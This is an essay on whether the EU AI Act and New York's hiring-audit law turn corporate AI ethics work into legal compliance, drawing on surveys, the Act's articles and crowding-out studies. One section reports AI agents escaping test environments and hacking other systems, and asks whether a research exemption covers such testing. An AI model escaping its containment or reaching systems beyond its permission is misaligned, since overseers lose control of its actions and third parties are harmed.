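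In the first tier, a company tries to stay outside the Act's scope. It might present the software's output as advice that a person is free to ignore, which the researchers call a human veneer, and then argue that the system has no real autonomy. People often follow such advice without much thought, so the risk to applicants would hardly change. The argument looks weak for hiring software, because the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations.

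The second tier covers exemptions. A company might label commercial work as scientific research, which the Act exempts. The researchers compare this to Japan killing about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption in the international whaling rules.

In the third tier, a company accepts that the Act applies but aims for a category with lighter duties. Education is on the high-risk list and general-purpose models have fewer duties, so a firm could market a product for schools as a general-purpose model that is also useful in education. The CV firm could similarly relaunch its product as an all-purpose document assistant. It would struggle to maintain that claim, because the Act judges a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's sales material, and the firm sells to recruiters. If the firm did sell a truly general tool, an employer that used it to rank applicants could become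 the provider and take on duties the employer is badly placed to meet.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that these are mostly hypotheses. Few companies have yet had reason to try them, and courts may reject some. In New York, most of the employers that replied to researchers had concluded that the law didn't apply to them, which suggests that the first and third tiers deserve the most attention.

### Deciding that a system is not high-risk

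The AI Act leaves one such decision to companies. Under Article 6(3), a system whose use is on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. It must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

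The provider makes this judgement itself. Yew and colleagues note that several scholars have criticised the provision as a loophole. "Materially influencing" is about as vague as New York's "substantially assist", and a company that wants to avoid the high-risk duties has the same reason to interpret it in its own favour.

The CV firm's main product can't use the exemption, because it never covers systems that profile people, and predicting how well an applicant would do in a job is profiling. If the firm added a feature that copies dates and qualifications from CVs into a standard form, an exemption would seem reasonable, because that is a narrow procedural task. If it added another that summarises each CV in five lines for a recruiter, it could call this preparatory work. But if the summaries tend to mention career breaks and leave out voluntary work, they could influence who gets an interview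 as much as a score would.

The firm would have a reason not to test the summaries too closely, because evidence that they put women at a disadvantage would undermine its claim that the feature poses no significant risk. Ethics work on the feature would then be optional and legally awkward, as it became for some employers in New York.

A provider that claims the exemption must still register the system in an EU database, most of which is open to the public. An authority can ask for the provider's written assessment, examine the system, and order the provider to comply if it disagrees with the assessment. A provider that misclassified the system to get round the rules can be fined. None of New York's 23 employers had to record their reasoning. But null compliance could still occur in Europe, because a company makes no entry in the database if it decides that its product isn't AI or has no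 use on the high-risk list.

### The dispute over research and internal testing

The argument about the research exemption has already begun over systems much more powerful than hiring software. OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. By mid-October 2026, the European Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

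Some lawyers argue that such testing falls outside the Act because of an exemption for research. The text gives this argument some support. Besides exempting scientific research, the Act excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it goes on the market, under Article 2(8). A developer could argue that this exclusion clearly covers laboratory tests of an unreleased model.

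The case for applying the Act looks stronger than the case against, at least for a provider whose models are already on sale in the EU, but no court has settled the question. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. An agent that hacks another organisation has reached the real world, although its developer can reply that it never intended a real-world test. Article 55 also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development, as well as from its sale or use. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt.

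If the lawyers who favour the exemption are right, these duties would not cover some of the most dangerous work AI developers do. Only the developers' voluntary policies and other laws would govern that work.

### What carries over to Europe

The AI Act avoids some of New York's mistakes. Wright and colleagues recommended that a law's scope depend on what a system is for, not on how much weight an employer says it gives the output. The Act mostly does this, apart from the exemption in Article 6(3). It also puts most testing duties on the provider. New York puts them on employers, though neither employers nor their auditors usually have access to the vendor's model and training data.

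More importantly, the Act requires companies to act on what they find. A New York employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and carry on, whereas the CV firm will have to deal with the bias. The firm also can't avoid a bad result by skipping the tests, because it may not sell the software without them.

Yew and colleagues suggest that the EU consider requiring independent risk assessments, because providers of most high-risk systems assess themselves. But outside assessors will help only if someone checks their work. New York's Local Law 144 requires independent auditors, and the Comptroller still found potential problems with audit quality and auditors' independence.

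European authorities will have stronger powers than New York's agency, but the agency also didn't use much of the power it had. It didn't need the right to see source code to notice problems in 32 published reports.

Local Law 144 made employers publish their audits, so students, civil liberties researchers and the Comptroller could find fault with them. Under the AI Act, the CV firm's bias results instead go into a technical file that it shows to authorities on request. This removes the fear of publicity that may have discouraged testing in New York, but it also means that if an inspector accepts a poor test, outsiders won't be able to find it.

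## What legal duties do to the staff, budget and authority of ethics teams

The CV firm can give a regulator a good technical file only if someone at the firm had the time and money to write it. The fourth premise of the conversion claim is that staff, money and authority move to the people who produce such evidence. The rival view is that ethics staff had little of these before, and that a legal duty is their best argument yet for getting more. Both could be right about the same company, since its total spending on AI oversight could grow while the ethics lead's share falls.

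### Legal risk as an argument for money

Deng and colleagues list four ways to win managers' support for responsible AI: make the work easier, appeal to long-term profit and reputation, point to customers who want it, or point to current or upcoming laws. The legal argument doesn't depend on managers sharing anybody's values, because even a manager who doesn't care how the software treats women wants to be able to sell it. The argument also covers the whole company, so the ethics lead doesn't have to win over each product team separately.

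Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024) interviewed 34 people in seven countries who worked in or around AI ethics auditing. They found that internal audits were spreading, often because of new or expected rules. But the audits concentrated on technical subjects such as bias, privacy and explainability, and auditors complained of having too few staff.

Lee and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 practitioners about privacy work on AI products. Privacy law and company policy largely determined what these practitioners did, and they had little motivation to do more than the minimum. An ethics team that wins its budget by citing a legal duty may get no money for work that the duty doesn't require.

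Arguments other than legal duty can also win support for ethics work. In two of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, work on explaining AI decisions gained support once customers visibly wanted it. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024), Mökander and Floridi studied the drug company AstraZeneca as it introduced audits of its AI against ethical principles. They asked staff what reason they had to carry out the audits and whether anyone was personally accountable for them. Deng and colleagues cite this case to support the argument from profit and reputation, not the legal one.

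Reputation also ranked first in a larger survey. Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde surveyed more than 600 members of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, between April and June 2025 for its *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*. The top three motives for governing digital technology were reputation (87%), consumer expectations (79%) and technological risk (62%). Legal duties are not among them, but the summary's subtitle is "Responding to Deregulation", so the question may have concerned motives other than law. Reputation and law are also hard to separate, because a company fined for a biased hiring tool would lose customers as well as money.

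### Building before the deadline

Anticipatory compliance is work a company does to meet a legal duty before it applies, such as creating the early policies, jobs and budgets that Deng and colleagues describe. The reviewers suggest that regulators use this effect deliberately. This would require few resources, but it works only while companies believe the duty will apply on the scheduled date.

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025), by the IAPP and the software company Credo AI, reports a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries from spring 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. The IAPP trains and certifies AI governance staff and Credo AI sells them tools, so both gain if companies take the subject seriously. Of the respondents, 77% said their organisation was working on AI governance. Among organisations that did not yet use AI, 30% were doing so.

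Most of this seems to have been extra work for existing staff, since only 8% were recruiting an AI governance professional. Only 10% complained that their board did not support AI governance, but 64% said the budget was too small for their obligations and aims. The survey can't show how much of the activity was due to the AI Act, because companies were also adopting generative AI quickly and had other reasons to want rules for it.

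The regional figures are slight evidence against the view that the Act was the main reason to hire. Organisations based in North America made up 65% of the sample but 91% of those with 11 to 20 people working on AI governance. European organisations made up 24% of the sample but only 4% of that group. But large American companies also sell in Europe, and larger companies tend to have larger teams wherever they are based.

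### Which department leads

The same survey asked which department had primary responsibility for AI governance.

| Department | Organisations where it leads | Share of those with an AI governance budget under $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 22% | 66% |
| Legal and compliance | 22% | 66% |
| IT | 17% | 65% |
| Data governance | 10% | 48% |
| Ethics and compliance | 6% | 61% |
| Security | 5% | 71% |

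Half of the organisations had put a privacy, legal or compliance department in charge, and very few had a separate department for responsible AI. Another 6% had put an "ethics and compliance" department in charge, but this figure probably overstates the role of people who do AI ethics work, because in a large company such a department mostly deals with bribery, conflicts of interest and staff misconduct. It may employ nobody who has questioned the design of an AI system.

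The figure for privacy may also be too high, because the IAPP's network consists largely of privacy professionals. AdExchanger, an advertising trade outlet, reported in May 2026 that IAPP research put the figure at 67%. This looks like a misreading, because in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025*, 67% is the share of respondents in privacy-led organisations who were confident of complying with the AI Act. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, told AdExchanger that companies had no consistent model yet.

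Privacy staff have taken on much of the work of AI governance. In *Privacy Governance Report 2024*, another IAPP survey (Kanthasamy, Saniuk-Heinig and Fischer, 2024), 69% of chief privacy officers had acquired responsibility for it, and over 80% of privacy professionals had some duty beyond privacy. The teams are mostly small. In the survey with Credo AI, 78% of respondents expected to need between one and ten people for AI governance over the next year.

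In that report, several companies describe how their programmes began. At Mastercard, the privacy and data strategy teams worked together on the GDPR, saw that AI would need similar rules, and in 2022 became one central programme. The programme employs lawyers, compliance officers, policy experts and data scientists. IBM extended its privacy office and adapted the tool it had built to track GDPR compliance. At the recruitment company Randstad, whose business is the closest of these to the CV firm's, the legal and data protection department noticed in 2018 that advanced analytics might raise legal problems. It brought in the IT department, and the two departments wrote the company's first AI principles in 2019.

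These accounts come from the companies themselves, but they fit the rival view better than the fourth premise. The companies say they already had staff and procedures because of privacy law, and then used them for AI. By their account, lawyers and privacy officers did not take this work from an established ethics team.

Privacy departments bring their own habits, though. The report describes a common shortcut, in which a company adds some questions about AI to its existing privacy assessment. A form designed around personal data will cover whether the CV firm may use an applicant's employment history, but may not cover whether the firm should mark people down for being unemployed.

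### More duties, fewer people

A law doesn't guarantee enough staff to carry it out, even in a field with as many legal duties as privacy. ISACA (2026), an association that certifies IT audit, security and privacy staff, surveyed more than 1,800 privacy professionals. The median privacy team had five people, down from eight a year earlier. This is a large drop, though part of it could come from a different mix of respondents. Half of the respondents expected a smaller budget within 12 months. 47% said that technical roles were understaffed, and 37% said the same of legal and compliance roles.

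Cisco, which sells networking and security products, got a more positive result. Security MEA's *AI Is Reshaping Data Privacy and Governance Priorities* (2026) reports on Cisco's survey of 5,200 IT, technology and security professionals with data privacy responsibilities. Ninety per cent of companies had expanded their privacy programmes because of AI, and 93% planned to invest more. The two surveys can both be right, because a programme expands when the same people take on another subject, and the IAPP's figures on added duties suggest that this is common.

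If a company must have a data protection officer, the GDPR requires it to give that person the resources for the job, let them report directly to top management, and not dismiss them for doing it. The AI Act creates no such post for AI ethics. Article 17 requires a provider's quality management system to cover resources and lines of responsibility, and Article 26 requires deployers to give human overseers the necessary authority and support. An ethics lead could cite either article when asking for money, but managers could comply with both by funding other staff instead.

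### What changes when lawyers take over

Suppose the CV firm moves its product review to a compliance manager in the legal department. From December 2027 she can stop a release that has not passed the conformity assessment, whereas the ethics lead could only advise. If she thinks Article 9 requires the two-day fix for the remaining gap between men and women, the data scientist will probably get two days to make it.

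She has much less power over the feature that marks down unemployed applicants, because the firm's lawyers have already cleared it. She can pass on the ethics lead's objection, but she can't call the release unlawful. If the ethics lead no longer attends the release meeting, the firm has lost some of its ability to discuss lawful products that may still be wrong, even though it has gained authority over legal defects.

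Companies can avoid that loss by keeping a separate forum for ethical questions. Randstad has an AI steering committee for strategy and key decisions, and a Data Ethics Advisory Board that can take up issues independently. Mastercard sends anything potentially high-risk to a council of senior leaders co-chaired by its chief privacy officer. These arrangements are promising, but their structure alone is not evidence that these bodies have ever stopped a product. Deng and colleagues found that formal review boards were still fairly rare and often lacked clear authority, money or a place in the development process.

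Lawyers also bring legal privilege, the rule that lets a client keep confidential communications about legal advice out of court. If an American company's lawyers commission a bias test, the company may be able to withhold the lawyers' analysis from a rejected applicant who sues, although it can't hide the underlying facts. Privilege could make testing more honest, because staff can record a ratio that suggests bias without having to give it to an opponent in a lawsuit. Employers in New York had no such protection for the audits that Local Law 144 required them to publish.

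Lawyers usually restrict who can read a privileged document. The data scientist who could fix the feature might never see the analysis, and the ethics lead couldn't quote it in an argument with the product manager. Privilege is also less reliable in the EU for a company that uses its own lawyers. The Court of Justice ruled in 2010 that privilege does not protect communications with in-house lawyers in the Commission's competition investigations, and national rules vary. A provider also can't use privilege to leave required test reports out of its technical file.

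A new department may also judge success differently. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* recommends that privacy or ethics and compliance departments lead AI governance, largely because respondents in organisations where they did so were more confident of complying with the AI Act. In organisations where ethics and compliance led, 74% were confident, compared with 67% where privacy led and 36% where IT led. But confidence is a poor measure even of compliance, and organisation size may explain some of it here. Organisations where ethics and compliance led had an average of 43,460 employees, against 24,565 for the whole sample.

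Other surveys suggest that a company can feel ready for an audit without knowing how it would handle a problem. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), a survey of more than 500 American business leaders, 74% said their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27% called their AI governance fully mature. Schellman is an audit firm and has an interest in finding such gaps. Its *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026) reports that most companies have some idea who is responsible for AI risk, but few know what happens when an incident occurs. ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll Reveals Rampant Uncertainty on Enterprise Landscape* (2026), which covers more than 3,400 professionals, also reports uncertainty about who is accountable if an AI system causes harm.

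An ethics team would want to know how many products it had changed or stopped, which would be a better measure of its authority than an expected audit result. The new compliance manager has little reason to collect that number if managers assess her by whether the file is complete.

### Ethics teams that companies closed or merged

Large technology companies were closing ethics teams before the AI Act became law. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, the company dismissed nearly all the team that studied bias in its algorithms. In early 2023, during a round of 10,000 job cuts, Microsoft closed its Ethics and Society team, which worked directly with product designers and once had about 30 members. That November, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to generative AI.

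In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, which had explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and moved its members to other roles. This case is harder to classify than earlier ones, because the team was hardly a product ethics team and the change had no obvious connection with a legal duty.

Microsoft's decision looks most like the fourth premise. The company disbanded the team that worked alongside designers but kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes its rules. Microsoft said that over the previous six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams and that office. If so, it may have spent more on responsible AI while losing a group that could raise objections early. But the AI Act was still a proposal, and the wider job cuts are a simpler explanation than a move towards producing legal evidence.

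The rival view is that these teams were easy to close because no law required their work. Deng and colleagues also report that design, user-facing and policy jobs in responsible AI are often insecure. A legal duty would at least oblige a company to give the required tasks to somebody else, but it wouldn't oblige the company to keep the people who worked on questions the law doesn't cover.

Merging an ethics team into another office is harder to judge than closing it. If the team joins the privacy office, a larger workload may crowd out its ethics work, or the team may gain a senior manager who can get a decision from the board. The team still has influence if its members attend design meetings and someone acts on their objections.

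### The delay as a test

The EU moved most high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, which allows a rough test of how the deadline affected ethics teams. If the deadline had been sustaining ethics work, companies should have cut or paused that work after the delay. If compliance tasks had been taking ethics staff away from other questions, the delay should have freed some of their time. A programme that carried on unchanged probably had another source of support, such as customers or managers who valued it.

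So far, the public evidence consists mostly of opinions. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, reported in June that banks were pleased to have more time, although they would still have to tell customers about chatbots from August. A bank that welcomes the delay could use the extra months either to test its credit model properly or to move the staff elsewhere. Banks are also a poor guide to other companies, because financial regulators already require them to manage the risks of their models.

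Ethisphere (2026), which sells services to ethics and compliance departments, surveyed 134 mostly large organisations in June and July, as the delay was becoming law. Only 2% named regulatory uncertainty as the obstacle to responsible AI adoption. The most common answers were concerns about accuracy and confidential data. Ethisphere concludes that these departments were not waiting for the EU and that the delay is "really a delayed bill".

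That conclusion goes further than the survey, which covered how ethics and compliance departments use AI themselves and what slows that use, not what keeps oversight teams funded. The survey does show that much work remained. Although 85% of the organisations had written AI policies, only 32% monitored or audited the use of AI tools, and 11% felt very prepared to answer questions about it from a regulator, an auditor or the board.

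Ethisphere's respondents also named investigation findings, disciplinary recommendations and employee monitoring among the riskiest uses of AI in their own work. Some of these uses fall under the Act's high-risk category for employment, so the compliance department could itself be the deployer. It would then have to produce evidence about its own tools, and the company would need someone else to check them.

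In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) calls the changes to the Act "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. Her criticism concerns the law, not what companies did with their programmes.

Vanta's *The AI governance confidence gap* (2026), published two weeks after the delay took effect, comes closer to measuring staffing. Vanta, which sells compliance software, reports one AI governance job for every seven jobs building AI, and many of the job adverts did not mention the EU AI Act. Employers may have lost interest in the Act or never recruited for it, and it is impossible to tell which from a single count.

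None of this shows that the delay caused any programme to shrink, or that any programme was unaffected by it. Even good figures from July and August 2026 might not capture the effect, because the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025 and some companies may have slowed down then. Others were already waiting for authorities to be in place when researchers interviewed them in autumn 2025.

A better test would follow the same companies from before November 2025 until the end of 2027. It would compare companies with high-risk products to those that face only the transparency duties, most of which kept their original date. It would also count ethics staff and compliance staff separately. If the CV firm cancelled a contract for help with its technical file, its spending on AI governance would fall, but the ethics lead might have more time to review the next version.

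## Questions the law does not ask, and whether companies still ask them

The ethics lead at the CV firm objects to software that marks applicants down for being out of work, but the AI Act doesn't clearly require the firm to address that objection. The fifth premise of the conversion claim is that companies stop asking such questions once they have legal ones to answer. This is true only if companies asked the questions before and stopped because of the law. Most of the evidence covers only one of these conditions.

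### What the Act leaves to the company

| Matter | What the Act requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to build a system at all | No banned practices; for high-risk systems, an acceptable remaining risk | Whether anybody needs the system, and whether something other than AI would work better |
| Systems below the high-risk line | Support for staff's AI literacy; transparency for some systems | Risk assessment, bias tests, human oversight |
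| Working conditions in the supply chain | For high-risk systems, a record of where training data came from and how people labelled it | The labellers' pay, hours and treatment |
| Environmental effects | For general-purpose models, a record of known or estimated energy use | Most other effects, including water use |
| A say for the people affected | Notice of some uses of AI; an explanation of some decisions | Whether to consult anyone beforehand |

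The Act mostly applies to systems that someone has already decided to build. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, argue that a provider should first have to show that AI solves the problem better than the alternatives. Article 9 comes closest to this by barring providers from selling a high-risk system if the remaining risk is unacceptable, but a product can meet that standard and still be pointless. The GDPR goes a little further, because an employer that has to write a data protection impact assessment must consider whether it needs to process applicants' data in this way at all.

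For systems not classed as high-risk, Article 95 encourages companies to adopt the high-risk requirements voluntarily through codes of conduct. The same article covers environmental sustainability. Providers of high-risk systems must report incidents that seriously harm the environment, but a data centre's ordinary electricity use does not count as an incident.

Because bad labels make a bad model, the technical file for a high-risk system describes how people labelled the data, but it doesn't have to cover what the labellers earned. A separate EU directive deals with labour abuses in supply chains, but it applies only to very large companies, so it would not bind the CV firm. The fundamental rights impact assessment doesn't cover labellers' pay either. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that Article 27 doesn't extend to every cloud contract or data-centre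 investment.

Article 16 requires providers of high-risk systems to comply with two EU accessibility directives. Hollanek and colleagues are therefore too pessimistic about these systems when they treat accessibility for disabled people as largely voluntary because Article 95 mentions it.

### A say for the people affected

*Participatory AI and the EU AI Act* (Ullstein, Jarvers and colleagues, 2025) examines the Act's 180 recitals for suggestions that providers or deployers should inform, consult or involve the people who use their systems or are affected by them. Of the twelve recitals that do this, eight suggest informing people and five suggest consulting or involving them, with one suggesting both. The paper then compares the recitals with the Act's binding articles. The articles keep most of the duties to inform, but neither Article 9 on risk management nor Article 27 on fundamental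 rights mentions consultation. Only Article 95, which is voluntary, explicitly promotes it.

The European Parliament's version of Article 27 included some participation by affected groups, according to *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), but the final text mentions it only in a recital, which says that deployers "could involve" them. The GDPR is stricter, as it requires companies to seek the views of the people whose data they process "where appropriate". An employer that buys the CV software may therefore have a stronger duty to consult applicants under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

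Companies seldom consulted the people their AI systems affected. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, surveyed 130 AI practitioners about one system each had worked on, and interviewed ten of them. Only 4% had involved the general public, although 28% said their system affected it. For people who were affected but didn't use the system, such as job applicants, 11% had involved them and 32% reported an effect. Practitioners who expected their system to affect a group were not significantly more likely to involve it. The gaps between effect and involvement are wide, but most respondents came from a paid survey platform, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

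Legal requirements were already part of the reason 28% of respondents involved outsiders or colleagues, and this group ranked that reason high. One interviewee described asking experts for "their professional OK" to avoid breaking any legal limit. Such advice is useful, but an expert who confirms that the CV software is lawful can't describe what it is like to be rejected by every large employer in a region.

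The fifth premise mostly fails on consultation because few companies were asking the question. The Act could have required them to ask it, but that is a separate criticism. Even companies that do consult may not be open to every answer. Bondre, writing for the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in AI, observes that it is hard for participatory projects to end in "don't build this", because they are funded and scheduled on the assumption that something will be built.

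### A fine for late parents

People who expect the law to weaken ethics work often cite crowding out, in which attaching a rule, payment or penalty to an act weakens the moral motive for it. The best-known evidence comes from day-care centres.

*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and a teacher had to stay with any child whose parents were late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late pick-ups. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who were at least ten minutes late. A babysitter earned that much in 30 to 40 minutes. The other four centres changed nothing. In the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine.

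The researchers' counts give these averages:

| Late pick-ups per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled lateness, and removing it didn't bring punctuality back. The familiar explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine let them pay for the extra time. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that, because the parents' contract with the centre did not specify what would happen if they were late, they may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing the place. The small fine would then have shown them that nothing worse would happen. If so, the parents lost a fear rather than a moral motive, and the experiment isn't evidence of crowding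 out.

Later research is mixed. When other researchers described the day-care situation to people in an online survey, respondents said the fine would make them late less often, the opposite of the original finding, and there was very little sign of crowding out. People's predictions about themselves are weaker evidence than a count of what parents did, but the result is a reason for caution. In 2024, other researchers replicated a 2017 experiment by Chao on incentives that put people off giving to charity. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) describes earlier findings on paying landowners to protect nature as mixed. Crowding out happens in some settings, but that doesn't show it will happen in a new one.

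There are good reasons to doubt that a company would behave like the parents. Their fine was small, and the researchers thought a very large one would have stopped the lateness. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined millions and authorities can take its product off the market, so it can't just pay and carry on. The parents who felt guilty also paid the fine themselves, whereas in the CV firm the ethics lead has the scruples and the firm pays. A fine on the firm gives the ethics lead no obvious reason to care less about unemployed applicants, though it may give managers a reason to talk about little besides the fine.

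The experiment also did not test the fifth premise, because it measured only lateness, the behaviour that was fined. To test the premise, the researchers would have had to check whether parents who paid for being late also became less considerate in ways that carried no fine, such as sending a sick child to the centre.

Killingsworth, a compliance lawyer, thinks the day-care result does apply inside companies. In *Modeling the Message* (2012), he argues that a compliance programme built on monitoring and punishment encourages employees to think about their own risks and rewards instead of what is right. An employee who thinks this way may break a rule when the chance of getting caught is low. Killingsworth's argument is about obeying rules, but if he is right, such an employee would also have no reason to raise a problem that no rule covers.

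### When India made companies give

Evidence about companies themselves comes from India, where a law requires qualifying firms to spend at least 2% of their profits on corporate social responsibility, such as schools or health projects. *Does a Government Mandate Crowd Out Voluntary Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Rajgopal and Tantri, 2023) found that qualifying firms that were already spending voluntarily before the law took effect spent less afterwards. An earlier version of the research put the fall at 67%, according to Columbia Business School.

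Voluntary spending had set these firms apart from competitors, and it no longer did once the law required every large firm to spend. The same firms increased their advertising, which suggests that many had been giving partly for their reputation. So although their behaviour looks like that of the CV team that learns to stop at 0.8, they may not have lost a moral motive. An ethics programme that exists to impress customers could shrink in the same way once the law requires every company to have one.

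The result covers firms that were already giving. The law may have led other firms to start, but it didn't bring every company up to the 2% minimum. In the law's early years, a company that spent less only had to explain why, and two years in, 37 of India's 100 largest companies were still below the minimum.

The study measured money, but the fifth premise is about the questions companies ask. The only evidence on those is remarks from executives. One told a newspaper that charitable giving had become "just about legal compliance". Another, quoted in a Columbia Business School research brief, complained that boards no longer discussed what the company did, only whether it would count as CSR under the law. The second remark is what we would expect if the fifth premise were true, but it is one person's description of other people's board meetings.

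India's law gives companies a number to aim for, which makes it easy to treat the minimum as the target. The AI Act mostly sets no such number, so a provider has to decide for itself what remaining risk is acceptable. People in the company therefore still have to discuss at least some of these questions until a harmonised standard or the company's own template settles them.

### What employees think the programme is for

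Business ethics researchers have studied a closely related question since the 1990s, when many large American companies were setting up ethics and compliance offices. In *Managing ethics and legal compliance*, Treviño and colleagues (1999) surveyed employees at six large American companies to find out which kinds of programme worked. *Are you thinking of instituting an ethics/compliance program?*, a report in the trade magazine Workforce, appears to describe the same survey and gives a sample of more than 2,800 employees. It credits the survey to Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that also sold ethics advice and collapsed after the Enron scandal.

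Programmes that emphasised shared values worked best, which is broadly consistent with Lynn Sharp Paine's distinction between integrity and compliance strategies. In companies with effective programmes, employees said there was less unethical and illegal conduct. They noticed ethical issues more, asked for advice more often, and were more willing to give managers bad news or report violations. They also thought the programme improved decisions, and they felt more committed to the company.

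Few things did more damage than employees' belief that a programme existed only to protect top management from blame. Workforce adds that such a programme can lead to more misconduct than having none, but the survey could not test this because all six companies had programmes.

Weaver and Treviño (1999), in *Compliance and Values Oriented Ethics Programs*, tested the distinction again in one large financial services company. Employees who thought the programme was about values did better on seven outcomes, and those who thought it was about compliance also did better on four. This counts against a simple version of crowding out, in which any emphasis on rules makes people behave worse, and is consistent with a company doing both kinds of work at once.

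Both studies rely on what employees reported at one point in time. People who like their employer may describe its ethics programme as sincere and its conduct as good, whatever the programme contains. The research also concerns employees who break rules, so it does not directly cover an ethics lead who challenges a lawful feature. The closest outcome in the survey is willingness to bring managers bad news.

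At the CV firm, how managers introduce the work could affect what staff are willing to raise. If the director says the firm needs the new bias tests in case an inspector calls, the data scientist who knows how to close the remaining gap may reasonably conclude that nobody wants to hear about it. If the director instead explains that the firm doesn't want to reject good applicants for bad reasons, the data scientist may feel invited to speak up, and perhaps the ethics lead will mention unemployed people as well. The surveys make this plausible, but nobody has tested it on AI teams.

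Ethical Systems' *Compliance & Ethics Programs*, a guide to research on company ethics, observes that companies generally pay much more attention to compliance than to ethics. It lists as an open question whether compliance crowds out ethics.

### Putting wider questions into a compliance tool

Some researchers have tried to keep companies asking these questions by building them into compliance tools. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) describes the most ambitious attempt, a free web application called the High-risk EU AI Act Toolkit. A team of academics in Britain, led from Cambridge, built it with an Italian AI company.

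The company approached the academics in late 2022 because it wanted a tool for complying with the coming Act. The academics were willing as long as the tool also drew on feminist, anti-racist and disability ethics. The tool has seven sections, which a product manager can return to throughout a project. Each task explains what to do and how it relates to the Act, and optional material goes further.

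The toolkit covers several matters that the Act leaves open. Before defining the system's purpose, a team has to describe the problem, explain why AI would solve it better than existing methods, and look up past failures of similar systems. The toolkit presents not using AI as a legitimate answer, and gives the example of a company that decided against building a recommendation engine for a gambling product. Other tasks cover the environment, labour conditions and how to consult affected groups, including whether to pay them for their time.

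The academics did not want ethics to look like something a team can complete, so the original plan had no way to mark a task as done. The company's staff pointed out that people in industry have to plan their time and budgets around end points. The two sides settled on colours that show progress, with no ticks or percentages.

The company also wanted users to adapt the toolkit to their industry. Anyone can now copy it as a template, add material and remove sections that don't apply to them. This makes the toolkit more practical, but it also lets a firm in a hurry delete the parts that the law doesn't require. During the project a global consultancy bought the company. It plans to pay for maintenance by selling clients customised private copies, while the public version stays free. Whether those copies keep the wider questions will depend on the clients.

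In August and September 2024, the team tried out the toolkit with three executives of a small AI provider, 17 staff of a multinational telecommunications company, and 54 practitioners on a master's programme. The sessions covered whether people could understand the toolkit and fit it into their work. Several participants asked whether completing all the tasks would make them fully compliant. That is a reasonable question for someone who answers to a regulator, but it suggests that people may treat even this toolkit as a list to get through. The team added an introduction explaining what to expect.

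Nobody has shown that the toolkit changes products. Hollanek and colleagues reported that people were already using the released version, but they gave no figures and left testing it in real projects to future work. They acknowledged that companies rarely use AI ethics toolkits.

Ullstein and colleagues found no binding duty to consult affected people, so they looked for passages in the high-risk rules where consultation would help a company comply, and identified 29. Article 10, for example, requires representative data, and affected people may know what a dataset is missing. They describe, as a model, a translation project in which more than 400 people from at least 20 countries helped create data for over 30 African languages. Article 9 requires companies to judge what risk is acceptable, and applicants could help the CV firm do this.

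This is a clever argument to take to a manager, because it presents consultation as a way to do required work well. But the paper analyses a legal text and doesn't measure whether the argument has led any company to consult anyone. Two of its five authors, Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, also ran the start-up workshop, which involved only employees.

### A floor or a ceiling

Defenders of regulation have a good reply to the fifth premise. They argue that the law sets a minimum, and that once a company has to do the basic work, its ethics staff can stop pleading for it and turn to harder questions. Floridi's soft ethics is supposed to begin at this point. At the CV firm, the ethics lead would no longer need to spend a meeting persuading the product manager to test for bias against women, and could use it to discuss unemployed applicants instead.

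Some evidence suggests that companies working on compliance can still ask questions the law does not. The privacy officers whom Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed treated the law as a minimum and also considered customers' trust. In the company Weaver and Treviño studied, employees' perception that the programme was about compliance was associated with better outcomes. The Cambridge toolkit is a small example, since a company that sought help with compliance ended up helping to write questions about whether to use AI at all.

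But a legal duty frees ethics staff for other work only if somebody else does the legal work. Staff at the start-up saw governance as competing with product work for time, and an ethics lead who also has to keep the technical file up to date will have less time than before. A legal minimum could also reduce voluntary effort, since the Indian firms that had been giving voluntarily gave less once there was one.

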